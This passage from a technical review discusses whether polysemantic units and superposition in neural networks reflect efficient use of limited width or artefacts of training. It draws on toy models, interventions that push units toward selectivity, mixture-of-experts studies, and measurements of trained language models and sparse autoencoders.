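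Their example from a language model is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as evidence of separate mechanisms for the same operation, but a shared mechanism sensitive to irrelevant words could make the same mistake. They also expect such behavioural signs to become subtle or disappear as models improve, even if the models' representations remain fractured, so correct answers cannot refute the hypothesis.

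### Consequences for later learning

The organisation of a network may matter more when it has to learn something new. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate this with the function y = |x|. A ReLU network can represent it as

y = k(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

with k = 1. Changing k changes the slope on both sides of zero, so an update based on positive inputs can also be correct for negative ones. A network that represents the two sides separately has no such link.

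They repeatedly trained networks on a new slope and then on the original one, using only positive inputs, and tested whether the networks still gave correct values for negative inputs. Hand-built networks with a unified representation forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch. The Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage on pictures. The benefit depended on the new task matching the existing organisation, and a large enough change in slope could still disrupt it.

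Lehman and Stanley also note that several unified representations can be equally plausible for the same data. Between −1 and 1, for example, |x| is identical to part of a repeating triangle wave. Calling one of these representations ideal therefore requires an assumption about what the network will need to learn later.

Gradient descent itself does not seem to prevent networks from learning regular hidden patterns. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the hidden activity of the first, and rewarded the first network for activity that was easy to compress. When the first network learned to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder, its output was almost the same as without the reward, but its hidden patterns were more regular.

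They also tested a transformer on division modulo 97, a task where networks often start to perform well on new examples long after they have learned the training examples. With weight decay, the fastest version of the method cut the median number of training steps the transformer needed to reach 99% accuracy on new examples by a factor of about 12. That count does not include training the second network.

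These results support the view that conventional training produces at least some of the disorganisation, since a different training objective reduced it. They don't settle whether polysemantic units are unnecessary, because Sheppard and colleagues rewarded activity that was easy to compress, and a layer's activity can be simple and regular even if each unit responds to several features.

### A possible benefit during training

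Sharing may also help a network learn quickly even if it limits the final result. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, tested this in a model with 1,024 sparse features. The i-th most common feature was present with probability proportional to i⁻ᵃ, and the task was to multiply its value by i⁻ᵇ.

In the baseline, every feature had its own dimension and gradient descent learned each one separately. Common features appeared in more training examples, so the network learned them sooner. By time t, it had learned roughly the first t^(1/a) features, and the loss came mainly from the rest. Adding up their contributions gives a loss proportional to t^(−α), where

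α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

For a = 1.1 and b = 0, α is about 0.09. At that rate, halving the loss would take about 2,000 times as many training steps.

In the other networks, a fixed random matrix compressed the features into at most 512 dimensions. The networks learned a transformation within this space and produced the output using the same random matrix, a bias and a ReLU. Midway through training, α was close to 1 regardless of a, b or the width, so halving the loss took only about twice as many steps. The reported tenfold acceleration refers to this difference in exponents, not to a tenfold reduction in total training time.

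The proposed explanation is that compression mixes common and rare features, so the network learns them at similar rates. After 1,000 units of training time, the baseline had learned about 400 features and had barely begun to learn the rest, while the compressed network had partly learned all 1,024. The compressed network's loss was lower at this stage but later levelled off because of interference, while the baseline's loss could keep falling towards zero.

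Having more dimensions than the compressed networks probably doesn't explain the baseline's slower progress. A network with 512 dedicated dimensions would have learned the same first 400 features by that point, so its loss would have been about the same as the baseline's.

A more serious difficulty is that the baseline had neither the ReLU nor the bias, so the comparison changed the readout as well as the amount of sharing. Mixing alone cannot explain the result, because rotating the features in the full-width linear baseline would leave its learning curve unchanged under plain gradient descent. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that the exponent of about 1 appeared only with the ReLU and bias, and they cannot fully explain it. Testing a full-width network with the same readout would help separate the effect of the readout from that of sharing.

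The random compression was also fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce shared dimensions because they speed up learning. The experiment used plain gradient descent, whereas language models are usually trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step and might reduce the disadvantage of rare features even without sharing.

If the effect occurs in larger networks, whether sharing is optimal will depend on when training stops. In these experiments, the best width roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in total computation. A narrow, shared layer could therefore be an efficiency optimum for a small amount of computation, even if a wider layer would eventually reach a lower loss.

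## What happens when networks are pushed towards selective units

The most direct way to compare the two explanations is to make a network's units more selective and measure the change in loss. If shared units are the best use of a limited resource, removing them without using more of that resource should raise the loss. If they are a training artefact, removing them should not raise it. The choice of resource matters because an intervention can hold one fixed while using more of another. For example, a network with the same number of weights may have more units or need far more training.

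### Starting with negative biases

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) changed little except the starting point of training. In their toy model, a fixed random matrix compresses 512 sparse features into 64 dimensions, and a layer of ReLU units followed by a linear readout has to recover all 512 values. Each feature is present with probability 1/64, so an input contains eight on average. They presented each feature alone and called a unit selective if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of the unit's summed responses.

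Networks with 1,024 units for 512 features reached the same loss when trained with different step sizes, but had very different numbers of selective units. In the network trained with the largest steps, 503 features had one selective unit each, five had two, and the other four had units that were almost selective. With small steps, many units responded to a large fraction of the features. The chance collisions described earlier cannot explain these units, because they put at most two features on a unit.

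The selective units had negative biases. A unit aligned with one feature receives that feature's value, which is at most 1, plus interference from about eight others, typically about 0.2 in size. A negative bias keeps most of the interference from activating the unit. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1. With biases that low, no unit is active and the loss has no gradient, so they added a small penalty that slowly pulled the biases towards zero until units began to activate. They switched the penalty off for the second half of training so that it would not shape the final solution.

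Networks that started this way became highly selective at every step size. An activity penalty could make them about as selective, but with a higher task loss. The effect of the negative start on the loss depended on the number of units:

| Units (for 512 features) | Loss compared with the usual start |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

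When units outnumber features, the polysemantic solutions are training artefacts in the strict sense, because training can reach a selective solution that does at least as well in the same architecture. Networks with 256 or 384 units have too few for every feature, and pushing them towards selective units increases the loss slightly, as the efficiency explanation predicts. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively hold that polysemantic units are how these networks compensate for having too few units.

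Even the most selective networks kept a group of units that responded to many features. Networks with 32 input dimensions had 33 of these units, those with 64 had 65, and those with 128 had 130. Together, the units calculate a linear function that adjusts the network's confidence in its output. The intervention also did not remove superposition from the network, since the input still held 512 features in 64 dimensions. When features became so common that an average input contained about 128 of them, almost no selective units remained.

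On a second task, calculating the absolute value of each feature, more selective networks had a lower loss. But the negative start reliably produced these networks only when combined with larger steps or a slower decay of the biases.

Wider layers require more computation, so Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by giving each unit a random subset of the usual connections. The loss rose so much that fully connected layers did better for the same amount of computation.

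### Making units compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested language models of up to 50 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. They replaced the usual nonlinearity with one in which strongly activated units suppress the others:

output of unit i = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the unit's input. In a layer of four units, an input of 4 to one unit and 0 to the rest produces an output of about 3.8. An input of 2 to every unit has the same length as a vector, but it produces only 0.5 on each, which is a quarter of that length. A feature therefore keeps its strength if it lies along one unit and loses most of it if it is spread over several.

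Models with this change performed like standard models 30–50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activity to a standard size, removed the penalty. The models then performed like standard models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

To measure selectivity, evaluators spent a minute or two looking at text that strongly activated a unit, without knowing which model the unit came from. They marked the unit interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the interpretable share rose from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of about five units among the 60 examined in each version, which could easily be chance.

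The normalisation makes it doubtful that this gain came without a drawback. If a feature is spread over many units, the competition shrinks its activity, but normalisation can enlarge it again for later layers to use. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Far more of its weak responses were unrelated to those words after normalisation than before. One researcher sorted the examples informally, knowing which came from before normalisation and which from after, but the difference was large.

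"Softmax Linear Units" treats the recovery in performance after normalisation was added as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since normalisation let the network spread features over several units again. Normalisation may also have made the models easier to train, which was why the team originally added it. The team later became more pessimistic about its measure of interpretability, because a unit can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many things when weakly active.

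### Removing most connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, mainly restricted connections rather than activity. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated calculations. The models also kept only the largest quarter of activations at each point.

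Gao and colleagues measured how tangled the models were by the size of their circuits. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activity. At the same loss on the training data, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. The quotation-mark circuit in one model needed only nine connections. One of its units detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double.

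The trade was expensive. Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. How the loss changed depended on what Gao and colleagues held fixed:

- With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but raised the loss.
- With the number of nonzero weights fixed, enlarging the model made circuits smaller and lowered the loss.

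The larger model has an advantage even if zero weights don't count towards its size, because it has more places to put its nonzero weights. Recording their positions also takes more bits.

Much of the extra computation arises because current processors handle scattered nonzero weights poorly and because the training method left many units permanently inactive, so it does not measure the benefit of sharing units. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other work, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally advantageous, or that removing it would require widening their layers from thousands of units to closer to the millions typical of sparse autoencoders.

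A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models have individually explainable roles, far more than in dense models. This strengthens the evidence that the sparse models are simpler internally, but it doesn't show how much performance they lose.

### Dividing the same connections among more units

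Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, added units while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. They trained a small dense network until it had nearly converged. They then split each unit into two or four sub-units, divided its input connections among them and copied its output connections. They removed the smallest weights to return to the original count, then trained both the split network and the dense one for the same additional time.

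In the main artificial task, the inputs came in groups of four, and the network had to detect whether all four inputs in at least one group were on. With eight groups and eight units, the dense network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each unit in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when Kong and colleagues divided the inputs at random.

Random splitting reduces interference because a sub-unit rarely receives all the inputs of two different groups. Kong and colleagues estimate that such collisions become about 128 times less common. But splitting also separates inputs that belong to the same group. When a unit's 32 inputs divide randomly into halves, all four inputs of a group end up together only about 10% of the time. With eight units, about 43% of groups therefore have no sub-unit that receives all their inputs. This probably explains much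 of the gap between 88.7% and 99.4%.

The dense network had enough units to solve the task, despite its poor accuracy. "On" inputs had values between 3 and 3.5 and "off" inputs between 0 and 0.5, so a complete group adds up to at least 12 and an incomplete one to at most 11. A unit that adds up one group's inputs and responds only above 11.5 detects that group perfectly. Eight such units solve the task with far fewer weights than the dense network had. The shared units were therefore an artefact of training, and splitting them helped at least partly because it made a good solution easier to find.

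Measurements of total capacity, which is limited by both the number of units and the number of features, support this. With eight groups, the dense networks used only 3.9 of the 8 available, so sharing was largely avoidable. Splitting by group raised the total to 7.0, and splitting at random raised it to 6.8. With 32 groups, the dense layer was already nearly full, at 7.7 of 8. Splitting by group raised the total to 16.9 and splitting at random raised it to 13.8, which required more units.

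Kong and colleagues also tested image classification on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, using image features from an existing network. The table shows the accuracy. For the informed split, they used the trained weights to estimate which inputs belong together.

| Units before splitting | Dense | Informed split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
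| 32 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% |

The gain almost disappeared in wider layers, as one would expect if it comes from relieving a shortage of units. Random splits did as well as splits based on the estimated groups, which may only mean that those groups were wrong.

To check whether width alone explained the gain, Kong and colleagues built control networks with the same number of sub-units and nonzero weights, but let sub-units of the same original unit share inputs. These controls generally did worse than the networks with separate inputs, and at large expansions they did worse than the dense networks too. Kong and colleagues conclude that separating the inputs is what matters. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate that effect, because the controls could also leave some of a unit's inputs unconnected and so discard useful weights.

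*DUNE* (2026) splits a polysemantic unit in a trained network into one sub-unit per concept. The sub-units' input weights add up to the original unit's, and the split is meant to leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The loss therefore need not rise, but the layer gets wider. A method like this can show that adding units is enough to make a network selective, but not that the network could have been selective at its original width.

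### Running only part of the network

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) used small autoencoders to test the prediction that mixture-of-experts models have less superposition because they skip many silent units. A learned router chose which experts to run on each input.

They first compared models with 100 features and the same total number of hidden dimensions.

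| Model | Total dimensions | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 20 |
| 4 experts, 1 active | 20 | 5 |
| 10 experts, 2 active | 20 | 4 |
| 20 experts, 5 active | 20 | 5 |

Mixture-of-experts models with more experts represented fewer features per dimension, so they had less superposition. The dense model had the lowest loss at every level of input sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Part of the gap may be because the mixtures used at most a quarter of their dimensions on any input. The mixtures also differed in their number of active experts, which is part of the formula for features per dimension, so the trend in features per dimension does not isolate the effect of having more experts.

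In a second set of experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues fixed the number of active dimensions and added experts, so the total number of weights grew. Superposition again decreased, but this time the average loss also fell. Their conclusion that interpretability need not conflict with performance therefore depends on not counting inactive weights towards a network's size.

They also describe a mixture of experts with no superposition and no error, as long as the number of features present never exceeds a fixed limit. It has a separate expert for every combination of that many features. With 100 features and up to five present at once, this would take about 75 million experts.

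Real language models show a similar trend. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 models on 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX and ordinary text. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers on only the 1 to 64 units whose average activity differed most when the concept was present. In mixture-of-experts models, a classifier using one unit was often nearly as good as one using 64. One-unit classifiers did much worse in dense models with similar numbers of active parameters.

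Total parameter count did not seem to explain the difference. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, outperformed a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts also tended to do better. Mixtral, the weakest of the mixture-of-experts models, runs a quarter of its experts, compared with about 6% for the sparsest model.

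The method favours mixtures in two ways, though. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on text that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They also reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, and a mixture offers many more candidates. In addition, a unit that identifies one concept well may still respond to unrelated things outside the test set. The results therefore show that concepts are more concentrated in individual units, but not that those units are selective.

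*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) used the same kind of classifier on features related to adapting a model to individual users. Mixture-of-experts models again did better than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, and the gap was wide when the classifier used a single unit.

These studies provide only part of the direct test that Shi and colleagues found missing. The toy experiments measure overlap between feature directions, but not in a real model. The language-model studies examine individual units without measuring overlap. Neither language-model study estimates how much selectivity reduces performance, because both compare existing models that also differ in other ways.

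### The cost depends on the budget

The studies that measured performance held different resources fixed, and their results vary accordingly.

| Intervention | Held fixed | Cost of greater selectivity or less superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Negative biases, more units than features | Units and weights | None; loss slightly lower |
| Negative biases, 256 to 512 units for 512 features | Units and weights | Slightly higher loss |
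| Competing units without normalisation | Width and depth | Equivalent to a 30–50% smaller model |
| Competing units with normalisation | Width and depth | About none, but features may be hidden |
| Sparse weights | Total weights | Higher loss |
| Sparse weights in a larger model | Nonzero weights | None; loss lower |
| Split units | Nonzero weights | None; accuracy higher, mainly in narrow layers |
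| Mixture of experts | Total dimensions | Higher loss |
| Mixture of experts | Active dimensions | None; loss lower |

Selectivity tends to reduce performance when units or total weights are scarce and fixed, and this effect tends to disappear when the network can have more of them. This would be expected if sharing units is an efficient use of limited width. The clearest exceptions are Jermyn and colleagues' networks with spare units and Kong and colleagues' dense network with eight groups. Both had enough units for a selective solution that was at least as good, but ordinary training often failed to find it.

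These drops in performance are hard to attribute to selectivity alone, because each intervention also changes how well the network trains. If the standard network is close to its optimum, the increase in loss is at most an upper limit on the benefit of features sharing units, since better training might have found a better selective network. If the standard network has trained badly, an intervention can reduce the loss for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Jermyn and colleagues' comparison is least affected by this problem, because its two kinds of network have the same architecture and loss function and differ mainly in their initial parameters.

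The studies also define selectivity differently. Chaudhari and colleagues call a representation monosemantic if its features overlap little, even if every unit responds to several of them. The language-model evaluations can count a unit as interpretable even if it still responds weakly to other features. An intervention that only moves features from a unit's strong responses to its weak ones would then appear to make the unit selective without reducing performance.

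## What measurements of trained networks show

If superposition is an efficient use of limited space, layers in ordinary trained networks should represent more features than they have dimensions, and the features should be arranged so that interference between them does little harm. Both predictions are hard to check because nobody has a full list of the features in a language model.

### Shared and selective units in language models

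In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for shared and selective units in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As in Herbst and colleagues' tests, they trained simple classifiers on small numbers of units, here to detect more than 100 named features. A classifier limited to one unit finds the unit that best tracks a feature.

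Some of the features were compound words such as "social security", which means something different from its two words taken separately. In early layers, many single units distinguished a compound word almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its two words. On a wider range of text, the same units also responded to many unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Adding up the activity of three such units separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because few other phrases activated all three.

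Word pairs are well suited to sharing because only one can end at a given position in a text. In the earlier example with two features in one dimension, all the error came from inputs with both features present, which never occur with word pairs.

In middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found units that seemed to respond to a single broad property, such as French text. One unit responded to the keyword "return" only in Go code, although many other programming languages use it. Setting a French unit to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, with little effect on other text. These units may still respond to rare features that the researchers' samples missed.

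This pattern resembles the capacity rule of Scherlis and colleagues, in which important features get their own dimensions and less important ones share. But it doesn't establish that any layer has more features than units. Gurnee and colleagues say that conclusive proof of superposition requires identifying more features than neurons, which they did not do. They still consider it evident that features outnumber neurons, because text contains so many names, facts and phrases. For example, they think GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons, of which there are 5 million. But the number of features a given layer represents can't be inferred from the number of properties in the world, as Chan's example of 10 million features showed.

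Single units detected compound words better than random mixtures of units did, in a test of whether units were polysemantic only because the features were not aligned with them. The units are therefore more meaningful than arbitrary axes, and misalignment is unlikely to explain all of the sharing. The result doesn't show whether the sharing comes from a shortage of units or from chance in training.

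Units in the first quarter of the layers also tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as one would expect if they had to filter out interference. But the biases don't show that the units themselves are shared, because selective units also need negative biases if the layer's input is in superposition, as in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks.

### How the loss falls with width

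In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for evidence of superposition in how a model's loss depends on its width. They began with Elhage and colleagues' ReLU autoencoder, using up to 10,240 features that occurred at different frequencies.

In the experiments, weight decay controlled the amount of superposition. Positive weight decay shrinks the feature directions, and the network drops many of the rarer features. Negative weight decay pushes every direction towards length 1, so the network represents all the features with overlapping directions.

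The loss depends on width differently in the two cases. If the network keeps only the m most common features, the loss comes from the features it leaves out. When the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/iᵃ, with a above 1, this loss falls roughly as 1/m^(a−1). At a = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%.

If the network represents every feature, the loss comes from interference. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared inner product of 1/m, so doubling the width halves that average. In the trained autoencoders, the loss fell approximately as 1/m for three very different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. It fell faster only when a few features were much more common than the rest.

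Among autoencoders of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss, so positive weight decay left the others with too little superposition for good reconstruction. If reconstruction is the only objective, this shortage is a training artefact, but it is the opposite of the one usually proposed, which is that training produces too much superposition.

Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output head as the feature's direction. The output head is the final matrix, which turns the model's activity into a score for every token. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, while the activity has at most a few thousand dimensions. Every token's row had nonzero length, and the average squared overlap between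 rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions.

To compare losses, they fitted

L = C/mᵇ + L₀

where L₀ is a separate constant for each combination of model family and test dataset. It accounts for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width, including uncertainty in the text itself. The fitted exponent b was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 predicted for strong superposition.

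The frequency of the i-th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/i. If a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens represented only the most common ones and dropped the rest, representing 2,000 tokens instead of 1,000 would reduce the loss from dropped tokens by about 18%. The measured exponent of 0.91 means that doubling the width reduces the width-dependent part of the loss by 47%. The measured losses are therefore much more consistent with models representing tokens in overlapping directions than with models dropping rare tokens.

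The exponent is less informative about polysemantic units. The output head has more tokens than dimensions by design, so token vectors must overlap if every token has one. This overlap doesn't show that hidden layers represent more features than they have units. The head also applies no nonlinearity to the individual dimensions of its input, so even a clear result from the head would not show whether individual hidden units are selective.

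The exponent also cannot isolate the head's contribution to the loss, because wider language models usually have more layers. Liu and colleagues expect the loss from the other layers to fall at a similar rate, since designers try to balance width and depth. They also cite an earlier, alternative theory, which predicts a loss proportional to 1/m because wider networks average out the noise of components that do the same job. They argue that this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need.

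Random directions also have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so overlaps of that size don't show that training optimised the arrangement. Liu and colleagues directly compared learned vectors with random ones only in their autoencoders. When features had similar frequencies, the most strongly represented ones overlapped more evenly than random vectors did.

### A lower bound that random directions reach

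Borobia and colleagues examined this problem in general, using the bound that earlier set a minimum for the leaks in networks with 50 units. If a linear readout gives each of d features in m dimensions a response of 1 to itself, the average squared interference between two features is at least

(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

The derivation uses a d × d table in which entry (i, j) is the response of readout i to feature j. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to d. The table has rank at most m, so the square of its diagonal sum is at most m times the sum of its squared entries. If S is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, then d² ≤ m(d + S). Solving for S and dividing by the number of off-diagonal entries, d(d − 1), gives the bound.

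The three directions at 120 degrees reach the bound exactly. For d = 3 features in m = 2 dimensions, the bound is ¼, the square of their inner product of −½. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.00023, which corresponds to a typical interference of 1.5%.

Random directions also come close to the bound, so closeness to it doesn't show that a code is well designed. In seven random codes, matched in size to real ones, the average interference was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the bound. Even a useless code can reach the bound exactly. This happens if a layer assigns two features to each of m axes, with both pointing in the same direction, so that no readout can tell the two features on an axis apart.

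The distance from the bound depends only on how evenly the code divides its dimensions among the features. With the best linear readout, the total squared interference on feature i is 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ is the feature's leverage. Leverage is the capacity defined earlier, but computed with the best linear readout instead of the inner product with the feature's own direction. The leverages add up to m, so the average interference is lowest when each equals m/d.

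Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 matrices from released models. Of these, 24 were the learned directions of sparse autoencoders and 16 were the output weights of computing layers in a single language model. All 40 had more interference than random codes of the same size.

| Code | Average interference as a multiple of the bound |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
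| The 40 released matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

An untrained, randomly initialised copy of the language model SmolLM2-135M was used to test whether sparse autoencoders produce uneven codes regardless of what they are trained on. In all ten layers compared, autoencoders trained on this copy came closer to the bound than those trained on the finished model. Most of the unevenness therefore seems to come from what the language model learned, although this evidence comes from one pair of models.

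The ratio depended more on the layer than on the size of the autoencoder. In one 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.20 at a middle layer and 1.02 at the last layer. In another model, increasing the number of learned directions from about 5 to 85 times the number of dimensions barely changed the ratio.

### Uneven interference and uneven importance

An uneven code can be better than an even one if some features matter more than others. Suppose 200 equally common features share 60 dimensions, and errors in half of the features count four times as much as errors in the rest. An even code gives every feature 0.3 of a dimension. An uneven one puts the important features in 40 dimensions and the others in the remaining 20, spreading the directions evenly within each group.

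| | Even code | Uneven code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a dimension, important features | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Share of a dimension, other features | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Squared interference on an important feature | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| Squared interference on another feature | 2.33 | 4 |
| Average interference as a multiple of the bound | 1 | 1.18 |
| Total cost, one feature of each kind | 11.7 | 10 |

The uneven code has 18% more interference on average, but that interference adds 14% less to the loss. This division is optimal for linear readouts, because a feature's ideal share of a dimension is proportional to the square root of its importance. A ratio of 1.18 is within the range of the released matrices, so their distance from the bound doesn't show that they are badly arranged.

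The result from Borobia and colleagues also doesn't show that the features are well arranged, because they used only the matrices and could not check whether the features with the most room were the most important. In the autoencoders of Liu and colleagues, the most common features had smaller overlaps, but those networks had known features and were trained only to reconstruct them. In small networks that compute, the ratio also depends heavily on which training loss is used, as the earlier results on squared and fourth-power error would suggest.

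### Estimates of the number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to estimate how many features a layer represents. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer and calculated pᵢ, the share of the total activity that belongs to learned feature i. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares of the activity, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. A layer is in superposition by this measure if F exceeds its width.

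In toy networks with known features, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights. For an early layer of Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues give two inconsistent estimates, 5,600 and 10,000, which are about 11 and 20 times the number of neurons.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a count above the width, but the count depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one test with a weak sparsity penalty, it kept growing with the size of the autoencoder. The formula also ignores correlations, so two features that always occur together in the same proportion can count as two, although one dimension could represent both. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare networks analysed in the same way, rather than as an absolute count.

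One such comparison tested a prediction by Elhage and colleagues about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. If interference makes networks vulnerable to them, training on adversarial examples should reduce superposition. In image classifiers, the effect depended on the task and the width of the network:

- With two classes, the number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original value.
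- With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%.
- In networks with one hidden layer, 8 units led to a decrease and 512 to an increase, even with ten classes.

These results suggest that networks add or drop features depending on how much room they have. Some results didn't fit this pattern, with moderate adversarial training sometimes increasing the feature count while stronger training reduced it. Adversarial training also changes the objective, so comparing networks trained with and without it cannot show whether the original arrangement was optimal for the original task. In a wide network, a higher feature count does not necessarily mean more superposition, because the count may still be below the number of units.

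In an experiment on a small logical task, dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, and the decline was sharper in narrow networks. This fits the earlier argument that redundancy leaves less room for other features.

The second experiment used small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences. Bereska and colleagues forced the networks' activity through fewer and fewer dimensions. The feature count stayed at about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting until the number of dimensions fell to that level. With still fewer dimensions, the networks lost features and eventually failed, instead of representing more features than dimensions. This is likely because these tasks use most of their features on every input, and the efficiency explanation predicts little or no sharing of dimensions in that case.

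### Problems with the measurements

Many measurements rely on sparse autoencoders, whose learned features may not match the network's own. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that even an optimal sparse autoencoder can merge features that often occur together.

A small example shows why. Suppose two on/off features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and an autoencoder has two learned directions but can use only one on each input. If it learns the original directions, its squared error is 1 whenever both features are present. If it instead learns the first direction and the sum of the two, the error is 0 when both are present but ½ when only the second is. Merging therefore gives a lower average error if the second feature occurs with the first more than half as often as it occurs alone.

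In a toy experiment by Mencattini and colleagues, an autoencoder that began with almost selective features moved towards mixed ones as its error fell. Their theory assumes that the true directions are at right angles, which superposition rules out, so it doesn't predict how much merging occurs in real models. Still, it shows that a learned feature that mixes two concepts is weak evidence that the network mixes them. The autoencoder may have merged them, or the network may have, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did with correlated pairs when dimensions were scarce.

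Standard tests may not detect such problems. Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any good measure of polysemanticity should satisfy. When they tested widely used measures on autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2, none clearly passed. Shi and colleagues describe experiments with autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

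Word identity causes a different error, as in the earlier example of "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa estimated how often this happens in GPT-2 by identifying units that responded reliably to a particular word whatever its meaning. Correcting for these units reclassified 6.5% of the neurons labelled polysemantic in one layer, and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider this a lower bound because they corrected for only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

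Even in sparse autoencoders, between 18% and 36% of the learned features active on words with several meanings responded similarly to different meanings. An autoencoder four times as large gave almost the same result. The effect of word identity was strongest in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found their shared units. Word identity probably doesn't explain all of that sharing, because their units responded to many phrases with no word in common.

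Units can also look more selective than they are. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 units in the final layer of the language model BERT, and did the same for 33 random directions. They compared both with random sets of ten sentences. Annotators judged the sets without knowing which were random.

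| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Single units | 80% |
| Random directions | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

The patterns often changed with the source of the text. One unit responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs in text from the website Quora, and to sentences describing historical events with dates in text from Wikipedia. On average, each unit had about 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

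The "units" here were coordinates of BERT's summary of each sentence. No nonlinearity acted on each coordinate separately, so one would expect them to be no more meaningful than random directions. The units that Gurnee and colleagues studied came directly after a nonlinearity, and they outperformed random mixtures. Even so, a coherent set of top examples is poor evidence that a unit is selective, especially if all the examples come from one kind of text.

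### Dividing polysemantic units between causes

None of these studies determines what share of a trained network's polysemantic units comes from a shortage of units, from chance in training or from unaligned axes. The correction by Ait Hou and Hwa comes closest, but it only removes units that were probably mislabelled. It leaves about 90% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 without an assigned cause.

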